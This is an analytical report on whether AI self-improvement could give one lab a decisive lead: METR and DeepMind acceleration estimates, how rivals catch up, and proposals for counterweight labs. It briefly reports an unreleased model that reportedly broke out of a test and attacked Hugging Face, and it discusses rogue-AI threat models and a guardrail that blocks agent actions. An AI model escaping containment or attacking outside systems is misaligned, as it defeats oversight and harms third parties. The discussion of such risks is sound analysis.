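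Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares this process to an epidemic. Each gain in research ability produces further gains, as each infected person infects others. If the average gain produces more than one further gain before the growing difficulty of research uses it up, the reproduction number is above one and progress accelerates. As AI nears the limits of a given method, the number falls back below one and the acceleration ends, unless somebody finds a new method.

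The time it takes to build and deploy a new model also limits the acceleration. If each gain doubles with every generation of models and a generation takes six months, a small initial advantage could grow at most fourfold a year, however much the company spent on research. The equation dA/dt = kA^(1+b) exaggerates how suddenly a leader could pull away, because in it better AI helps research immediately.

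Burtsev also compares different arrangements of laboratories. When three labs keep their discoveries largely to themselves, the one with the strongest internal loop gradually draws ahead. When they share a great deal, progress can become self-reinforcing across the group even though no lab could achieve this alone. In the simulation, labs that shared heavily took 2.8 years to get from human-level to far superhuman AI, while closed labs took 6.1 years despite putting in more effort. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, so the years are not forecasts. But the comparison raises a difficulty for an open counterweight lab, because sharing its methods could bring superhuman AI closer while preventing one company from keeping the gains.

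AI progress might speed up in some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues think that rapid gains are more likely in tasks whose results a computer can easily check, including much of mathematics and programming. A developer might then get far ahead in writing algorithms without a similar lead in judging people or running a factory. That would still be dangerous, because the lead could include finding software flaws, where results are also easy to check, but most accounts of a decisive strategic advantage require more than this.

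### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. His first concern was that models were speeding up progress by helping to build their successors. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes him as saying that this "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". A few days later Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's research and development on models. According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (CityNews, 2026), this means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

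In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), says that DeepMind had surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but people still had to correct about 88 per cent of the changes. The share of changes that DeepMind handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September.

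DeepMind also tracks its models with an index of 92 tests. After 1 April 2026 the index rose about 30 per cent faster than before (0.118 points a month, up from 0.091), but the difference was not statistically significant. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more money and computing power.

Google's leaders sounded more confident. Co-founder Sergey Brin said the same month that Gemini was already helping to create the next Gemini. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both claims may be true despite the October figures, because those figures covered the months up to September and AI can contribute a great deal to research without making it measurably faster. But neither man gave a number,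 and Google, which sells AI, benefits when people believe that its models improve themselves.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and concerns only Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. It estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch index, or about two years of ordinary progress in one. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

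METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic's pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help.

The result surprised some specialists. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released, so someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

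METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question of what caused the acceleration.

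Faster progress does not by itself prove that AI is improving AI, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of ability began to rise faster at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On those three measures, reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The faster progress probably owed much to new training methods and to the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer.

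Staff report much larger gains than have been measured. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, even this implies that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher can do. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI helped as much as making every employee work four times as fast would.

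A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments, so the METR estimate is more useful than the size of the personal gain. Based on that estimate, AI is likely already speeding up research at one leading company. But a single year of data can't establish that b is positive, which would mean that each new generation of models raised the pace further. If Anthropic had simply gained a very good assistant, its pace might double once and then stay there. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. In lectures in November, Christiano expected much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research.

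If one company speeds up before its rivals do, its lead grows in months as well as in ability. Suppose ability normally grows tenfold a year, and a company three months ahead doubles its pace while its follower does not. A year later, the leader is 15 months of ordinary progress ahead, and its ability has gone from 1.8 times the follower's to about 18 times. If both had doubled their pace, it would be only about 3 times.

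If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and Google at roughly its old one, that would fit the first case. However, the two companies use different indexes, and in mid-November Google's best public model was only five points behind Anthropic's. Either the difference in pace is smaller than it looks, or it is too recent to show in released models.

### Slower advantages of size

A company can also get ahead through ordinary economic advantages, which build up over years instead of months and would exist even if AI never did any AI research.

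The clearest of them is the fixed cost of training, which a company pays once however many customers it has. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that training a model in the class of Google's best costs up to $400 million, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. At $400 million, a company that sold 40 trillion tokens would have to recover $10 per million tokens, while one that sold 400 trillion would have to recover only $1 and could charge less or earn more. Google could also absorb a costly mistake. It abandoned another model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, after announcing it in May.

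Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Electricity grids and water pipes are the usual examples. Frontier AI resembles them in that competing developers each pay for much the same thing.

AI customers care a great deal about quality, and developers can buy quality with larger training runs. As the market grows, the leading companies may therefore spend more on each model, so the cost of entry rises along with sales. This favours an oligopoly, a market with a handful of large companies, more than a monopoly. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) say that the scarcity of good training data and competition for skilled staff also concentrate the market.

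User data might strengthen a leader further. When people use a model, the developer learns where it fails and can train the next one on those cases, and the better model attracts more users. Yet having many users is evidently not enough. Google's search, email, maps and browser each have more than a billion users, but iDNES.cz reports that some Google employees thought OpenAI and Anthropic were moving faster. This is perhaps because ordinary searches and emails are poor training data for difficult work such as programming. Records of professionals using AI agents may be more valuable, and a leader in that market would have more of them than its rivals.

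Revenue probably does more than user data to widen a lead. A better model brings in more money, which buys more compute, which helps train a better model. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns 'self-improving AI' could arrive sooner than expected* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's sales were running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 and that the company expected that rate to reach $50 billion by the end of June.

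But these figures also show a leader losing ground. In the spring of 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. OpenAI's far higher initial sales did not prevent Anthropic from gaining on it. One reason is that AI developers pay for much of their compute with investors' money, and investors will back a promising challenger. If investors became less willing to do so, current revenue would matter more and the leader would be safer.

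A lead can also help a developer recruit, because many researchers want to work with the best models and the most chips, and shares in a fast-growing company can make them rich. But a leader can also lose researchers, who take their knowledge with them. In August and September 2026, two researchers, Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic after concluding that AI companies were moving too fast, though two departures are weak evidence of a wider trend at a company with thousands of employees.

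AI may not be a natural monopoly, partly because it costs money to run as well as to train. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, so a single supplier can serve the whole world. An AI model uses chips and electricity for every answer, and when chips are scarce the leader may be unable to serve every customer, however much they offer to pay. Large customers also have good reason to keep a second supplier in case the first raises its prices or cuts them off.

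Quirke and colleagues object that nobody needs one model that does everything. They propose software that sends each question to the most suitable of thousands of specialised models, so that small developers could compete in their own fields. Several of these researchers work for Martian, which builds such software, so they have an interest in the idea. The proposal seems sound for routine work, where a cheap model often does as well as an expensive one. It does much less to restrain a developer whose model is best at AI research itself, because a collection of weaker models may not be able to do that work at all.

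The economic forces therefore point to a few large companies rather than one, and any one of them would probably need years to drive out the others. But these forces could still determine who benefits if AI research suddenly accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the research loop, so during a sudden acceleration a company would have roughly the chips it had already bought or rented. If AI researchers need many chips for their experiments, the company with the most compute would gain the most from automating research, even if a smaller lab had equally good models when the acceleration began.

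## How rivals catch up, and how far apart developers are now

In the model of a growing lead, a follower has to repeat the leader's work. Real followers copy much of it, which is the main reason to doubt premise 2, that a lead would not close by itself before its holder could use it.

Copying narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method makes everyone's chips twice as productive, the company with ten times the chips keeps its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined.

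### Published methods and rediscovery

When a lab publishes a method, competitors can read about it the same day, but they then have to check that it works and train a new model with it. In Epoch AI's example, the training alone takes three months, during which the leader makes further progress. Leaders can also use methods that their rivals publish. DeepSeek has published a model design that saves memory and a cheaper way of training models by trial and error, and richer labs were free to adopt both.

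A leader can close this channel by keeping its methods secret, as the big American labs now mostly do. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the end of publishing would soon lead to far more divergence between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, a forum post criticising such scenarios for leaving out open models, quoted the prediction a year or so later and said it was not holding up well. Measurements up to mid-2026 mostly support this assessment.

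Rivals can often work out a method for themselves once they know it exists. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview's score on one test 4.3 months later, according to *How far behind are open models?*. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of the full o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

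New companies can also catch up quickly. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), says that many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly match the best open models, and that some of them had started work on large models only after DeepSeek's success. But these companies caught up with other followers, not with OpenAI or Anthropic.

To prevent rediscovery, a company would have to hide that it had found anything, so it could not sell the result. Export controls don't stop ideas from spreading, but they limit the chips a follower can use to test them. This limit matters because MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do their own research. However, Second Thoughts reports that smuggled chips fill many of China's AI data centres, and Chinese companies can also rent computing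 power through the cloud.

### Staff who change employer

A researcher who moves to a rival knows which experiments failed as well as which succeeded, and companies rarely publish their failures. The new employer can use this knowledge within weeks. Good security protects a company's files but not what its former employees remember. California, where most American labs are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor.

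The movement of researchers between employers mostly helps companies that can pay high salaries. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Some researchers leave rich labs for poorer ones, for example OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but others move the other way, especially from universities.

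Among the rich labs, staff moves may do more to narrow the gaps. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* described a "massive talent exodus" from OpenAI and named Anthropic as where the most brilliant and motivated people go. It still rated Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as effectively tied at the start of the year.

### Distillation

In distillation, a follower sends a large number of questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital describes this as turning part of an expensive discovery process into a cheaper learning problem. A follower can start as soon as the leader sells access. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models.

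How much ability distillation passes on depends on the skill and on the size of the new model. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 97 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers, scored 94 and 62 per cent. A model with only 1.5 billion, trained the same way, scored 84 per cent on MATH but 34 per cent on the science questions. Distillation therefore seems to pass on a narrow skill more easily than broad knowledge.

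Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, which isn't enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. Distillation also mainly helps followers catch up, since they need a better model to learn from. Second Thoughts suspects that progress in China would slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

Leading developers can block suspicious accounts and enforce their terms of use. Sequoia expects these measures to make large-scale distillation harder, slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but not to stop state-backed efforts. Keeping the best model internal is much more effective, because rivals then cannot query it.

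### Open weights and falling cost

Anyone who downloads an open model doesn't have to train it. They only have to wait until some open developer reaches a given level and publishes its model, after which the ability spreads almost at once. Others can then build on the model. A commenter on the *AI 2027* post pointed to DeepScaleR, a very small model that was terrible at nearly everything but became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training.

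This channel depends on companies choosing to publish their models, and companies change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by the spring of 2026 Meta seemed to be moving towards closed ones, though it said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open developers would run into funding difficulties as early as late 2026, and that the effects on their models would show three to nine months later. Governments could also intervene. Leicht wrote in *Locked Down* in August that American officials were considering restrictions on open models.

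Even without open weights, a given level of ability soon becomes cheap to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using a model to reach a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. The estimate excludes the cost of training. The cost of answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75 per cent accuracy fell from about 30 cents each in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

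Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less compute over time. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025 with around 85 times less training compute. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative and thinks xAI used its compute inefficiently, so this is an extreme case.

Falling costs help rivals match older models more than they help them catch up with the newest ones. Leicht, quoted in Second Thoughts, says that the abilities of Claude Mythos might be very cheap in a year, but that its successor will cost more than Mythos did. A shortage of chips can slow the fall in costs. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been declining, but by the spring of 2026 they were rising steeply.

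### The gaps in late 2026

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic led Artificial Analysis' index with 65 points, three ahead of OpenAI and five ahead of Google. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, though that score does not cover Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 46 in late October, so Moonshot, the best Chinese developer, was about level with Meta, one of the five American developers.

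The rankings can change quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. Ten weeks later, Google was third. Artificial Analysis had changed its index in the meantime, but Google had also released its Gemini 4 models. Google's rise shows how fast a company with its own chips and enormous profits can recover, but it is only limited evidence that a non-profit could do the same.

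Open models gained the most ground in the summer. In June, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's index at the time with 60 points, and the best open models had 44. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 then scored 51. By mid-July, according to Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 and cost about a third as much per task. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

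By late October the gap had grown again, with Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points behind the leader on the new index. The arrival of Claude Fable 5.2 widened the gap to 19 points. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still gave the difference as 11 to 12 points, which matches the October scores. It also reported that, on a separate measure called the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days.

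Two Western companies also released large open models, but neither model matched the closed leaders. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

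Several researchers convert such differences into time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks up when a closed model first matched each open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects such estimates for particular skills and for general ability.

| Published | Models and test | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 93 days | EconoTimes |
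| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Open models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis' index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| May 2026 | Best open models, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Best open models since 2023, Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months | Epoch AI |

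The lag is three or four months on broad indexes and six or seven on the specialised tests. FutureSearch reports that the US government's AI testing centre found a lag of eight months when it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models to well-known public tests. If they do, the longer lags are more accurate. Interconnects likewise finds that closed models are more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

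Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the gap between American and Chinese models is similar. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Second Thoughts put the gap at about eight months in the spring of 2026. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the time China needs to expand its own chip production, but is much less certain about what will happen after that.

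### What the figures leave out

A gap in index points does not convert to a fixed number of months. The four-month lag Epoch AI reports for open models corresponds to 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. At OpenAI's pace, open models were about eight months behind.

Much of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. A model that is probably worse can therefore pass. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would be six months.

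The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured backwards from the follower's model or forwards from the leader's. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level by November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Measured forwards from GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, the gap was more than eight months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fell short in January and only K2.6 beat it. A follower can use the backward measure to see how far it has to go to reach the past frontier, but a leader needs the forward measure to know how long its present advantage will last, and nobody can calculate that until the advantage has gone.

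Epoch AI's estimates are hard to compare because they use different methods. The *AI 2027* post cites an earlier Epoch estimate that open models were about a year behind, while the October 2025 estimate found an average lag of three months over much of the same period. The difference between the two doesn't show that open models caught up by nine months.

Scores also bunch together when tests become too easy. On MATH, R1 scored 97 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter model that learned from it scored 94, a gap of only three points even though the smaller model made about twice as many mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists several once-standard tests that its index no longer uses, including GPQA Diamond and a shorter version of MATH. Replacing them changes the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and came fourth on the previous version of the index, according to Artificial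 Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but scored 46 on the new one.

The gaps between developers also vary by kind of work. On sudo L7, a test of engineering judgement published on the page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 51 per cent, OpenAI's best model 34, Kimi K3.1 Pro 17, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder 16 each. The test has only 60 tasks, so small differences mean little, but a threefold difference is hard to dismiss. Anthropic's lead in this kind of work appears to be much larger than its three-point lead over OpenAI on the general index, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

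The most serious limitation is that rankings leave out models that labs keep private for safety, business or competitive reasons. Epoch AI warns that its figures may therefore understate the gap.

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back, is the clearest example. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was slightly ahead among widely available models, with GPT-5.5 scoring 158.2 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 156.2. But Anthropic's engineers were already using Mythos, which had broken records on programming tests, so Anthropic may well have been in front. It is impossible to be sure, because OpenAI may have had a stronger unreleased model of its own. Leicht mentions one in August, which had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

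Restricting Mythos also kept rivals from training on its answers or using it for their own research, either of which might have helped them catch up. The limit on research use may matter more as AI takes over research. Engineers at Google DeepMind already depended so much on Anthropic's public models that, according to Second Thoughts, several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch to Google's tools. But because Anthropic had announced Mythos, its rivals knew that such a model was possible.

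### Whether leads will keep closing

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that no country can build a lasting lead in AI by abandoning safety rules, because AI abilities spread too fast. Abiri's main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If that is typical, a government that gives up regulation gains at most a few months' advantage, and ordinary competition already prevents the monopoly that a counterweight lab would be meant to prevent.

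The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a period that ended before AI did much AI research, it compares only released models, and percentage gaps shrink as tests become easier. Abiri is right that leads have been short, but later estimates suggest that they settled at several months and did not keep falling towards zero.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the winner of a race to human-level AI may not be able to dominate the losers. In that case, the losers have time to catch up and much less to fear from coming second. They also acknowledge the opposing argument that if AI can greatly accelerate its own development, the first country to reach that point could soon have a decisive strategic advantage.

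Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer who spent 13 years at Microsoft, argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. An operating system such as Windows becomes more valuable as more people use it, because programmers write software for it, and customers who leave lose that software. Language models do not lock people in this way, and the cost of switching between them can stay close to zero. Naam says that competition between several closed developers already greatly reduces the danger of monopoly, and that open weights reduce it further.

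Customers' behaviour in 2026 supports Naam's view of switching. Claude Code had been the almost undisputed leader among programming agents, but by the spring many AI insiders were moving back to OpenAI's tools for coding and research. The Contrarian's *The Triple Threat of Big AI* disagrees with Naam, arguing that high entry costs and data from users make the leading models effectively impossible to catch. Yet the article also says that DeepSeek nearly matched the American leaders at a reported tenth of their training cost. Both companies at the top of the market are American and very rich, but neither has gained a lasting lead over the other.

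In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur agree that the models are largely interchangeable and easy to switch between. They expect this to drive prices down towards the cost of running the chips. To earn lasting profits, developers would then build business software around their models and deliberately make it hard for customers to leave. Naam could therefore be wrong about the developers even if their models are interchangeable.

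A bigger difficulty for Naam's argument is that switching costs concern market dominance, so they matter only for models that a company sells. If a developer kept a far better model for itself, its customers could leave without reducing its capability lead. Naam says he would change his mind about spreading AI widely if there were evidence that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction, but a developer could gain a dangerous lead with a model that posed no such risk on its own.

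Competition might even encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a long lead can sell access at a high price, while a lab with a narrow lead may do better by using its best model to build products that its rivals cannot match. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as labs with narrow leads. They would lose most of their income from selling access if they withheld their models, and Altman has rejected the idea, saying he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands". The incentive to withhold a model would still grow if it became more valuable for doing research than as a product.

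Those who expect a decisive lead disagree most with the sceptics about whether followers can keep up once AI automates research. Almost all the evidence that followers keep up comes from years when people did nearly all the research. Second Thoughts says AI tools were not good enough to speed up research dramatically until recently. Epoch AI accepts that frontier companies could pull away by running more copies of the best models as researchers, even if their advantage in chips stayed the same. FutureSearch forecasts that the winner will be whichever lab best automates its own research.

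In the lead-growth model, a four-month lag means about a twofold difference in effective compute at today's pace, but about a 2,000-fold difference if progress runs ten times faster throughout. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development, argued in reply to the forum post that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it is long enough to make an open model a year behind irrelevant. When a critic asked for supporting research, the writer answered that the claim follows from the takeoff speed the scenario assumes. The argument therefore gives people who doubt that speed no reason to accept its conclusion.

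The measurements so far are inconclusive. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose only from three months to four, and Google climbed back to within five points of the leader in November, after METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. But the data behind the four-month figure end in May 2026, and all these comparisons leave out the internal models that do the research. Followers can also automate research, using models they buy from the leaders or open ones such as Kimi K3. If the leaders stop selling their best models, followers will have to rely on tools that are at least several months old, at a time when a delay of that length matters most.

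## What a counterweight lab is, and whether comparable AIs restrain each other

A counterweight lab would have to keep building frontier AI, or defences against it, even if the leaders stopped selling their best models and no customer paid for the work. Premise 3 is that this would restrain the leader.

### Competitors, watchdogs and public services

An ordinary competitor also limits a leader's power, but only as a side effect of seeking profit. It may give up when catching up becomes too expensive, or sell itself to the leader. A counterweight lab exists to keep the leader's advantage small, so it should carry on at a loss and refuse to sell. Outsiders may be unable to tell which kind of lab they are looking at until its financial interests conflict with its stated purpose.

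A watchdog, such as METR, examines other developers' AI but has no comparable system of its own. It can warn a government about a dangerous lead but can't offer an alternative. A public service gives AI to people who would otherwise go without. Models a year behind the frontier can do this well, but they would be little use against a leader that had pulled far ahead.

Early OpenAI combined these roles. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* describes it as a check on Google, then the undisputed leader. But according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, in June 2015 Altman wanted its mission to be creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. A lab strong enough to restrain the leader may also be strong enough to overtake it, and the world would then need another lab to restrain the new leader.

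### How a lab could restrain a leader

The most direct way for a counterweight lab to restrain the leader is to match its ability. The lab need not publish anything. If the leader used its AI to attack computer networks, the lab's AI could help defend them, and a government that distrusted the leader could turn to the lab instead. Matching the leader costs more than anything else a counterweight could do, and it works only while the lab's best system is close to the leader's best, including any system the leader keeps private.

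A lab can also spread AI capability by releasing what it builds. In December 2015 Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, in an interview that the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes. Release gives strong AI to far more people than one lab could otherwise reach, including some in countries where the leader's government has no authority. But a lab can only release what it has, so if its model is a year behind the leader's, everyone gets year-old AI and the leader keeps its lead.

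Hiring the leader's researchers both weakens the leader and strengthens the counterweight lab. Musk wrote that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000, plus shares. Ian Goodfellow, whom it was trying to hire from Google, was then earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year.

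Sutskever explained in February 2016 that people mattered so much because the field lacked key ideas and top researchers produced them, while massive computer clusters were less important. Compute now costs AI companies more than staff, so losing a few researchers probably hurts a leader less than it would have then. But Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that frequent departures can still interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

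Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose work helped to create modern AI, appealed to researchers' consciences instead. In an open letter published in October, he urged those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies and join the search for safer AI (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledged that staying gives them far more information and resources. If only the most worried researchers leave, a company may also become less careful without slowing down much.

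A lab may try to change the norms of the field. In November 2015 Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning, rather than any one company. Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. A lab can set an example like this without having the best model, but so can a commercial competitor. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg announced that the company's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for its models, and encouraged other companies to do something similar. A developer set on dominating everyone else could ignore such examples.

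### Bengio's defensive labs

A counterweight lab could also concentrate on defence. Bengio (2023) proposed a network of such labs in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. He expects regulation to fail somewhere, because some countries will have weak rules, some companies will neglect safety and criminals will ignore the law. Somebody may then build a "rogue" AI, one that carries out harmful plans whether or not a person intended it to. If it is smarter than people, detecting and stopping its attacks will require AI that is at least as smart.

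The labs would be non-profits in several democracies, independent of governments but funded largely by them. Each would follow its own line of research and share its progress with the others, so that all had comparable AI. If democracy collapsed in one country, or one lab lost control of its system, the other labs could restrain it. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power. The rules would forbid the labs from using AI for military or economic dominance.

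Bengio rejects a commercial lab because its investors would want market share, which would discourage the lab from sharing discoveries. They would also dislike some safer designs, such as an AI that cannot act on its own, which has far fewer commercial uses. He rejects a government lab because a government might use the AI against other countries or its own opponents. If several democracies negotiate the funding together, it should be harder for any one of them to redirect the work.

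Unlike the early OpenAI, the labs would keep secret any advances in AI ability and their defensive methods, which attackers could otherwise study and design ways around. Bengio assumed that a rogue AI would probably come from the latest published research, which a secretive network could stay ahead of. This assumption was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, when the leading companies keep some of their strongest models private. The network would have to reach the frontier itself to defend against one of those models.

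In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is working on one kind of defence. Its design, Scientist AI, is a system that learns to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, but does not act (LawZero, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an AI agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that acts often. If each of 1,000 actions carried an independent 0.5 per cent risk of harm, a limit of 1 per cent would let all of them through, and some harm would be almost certain.

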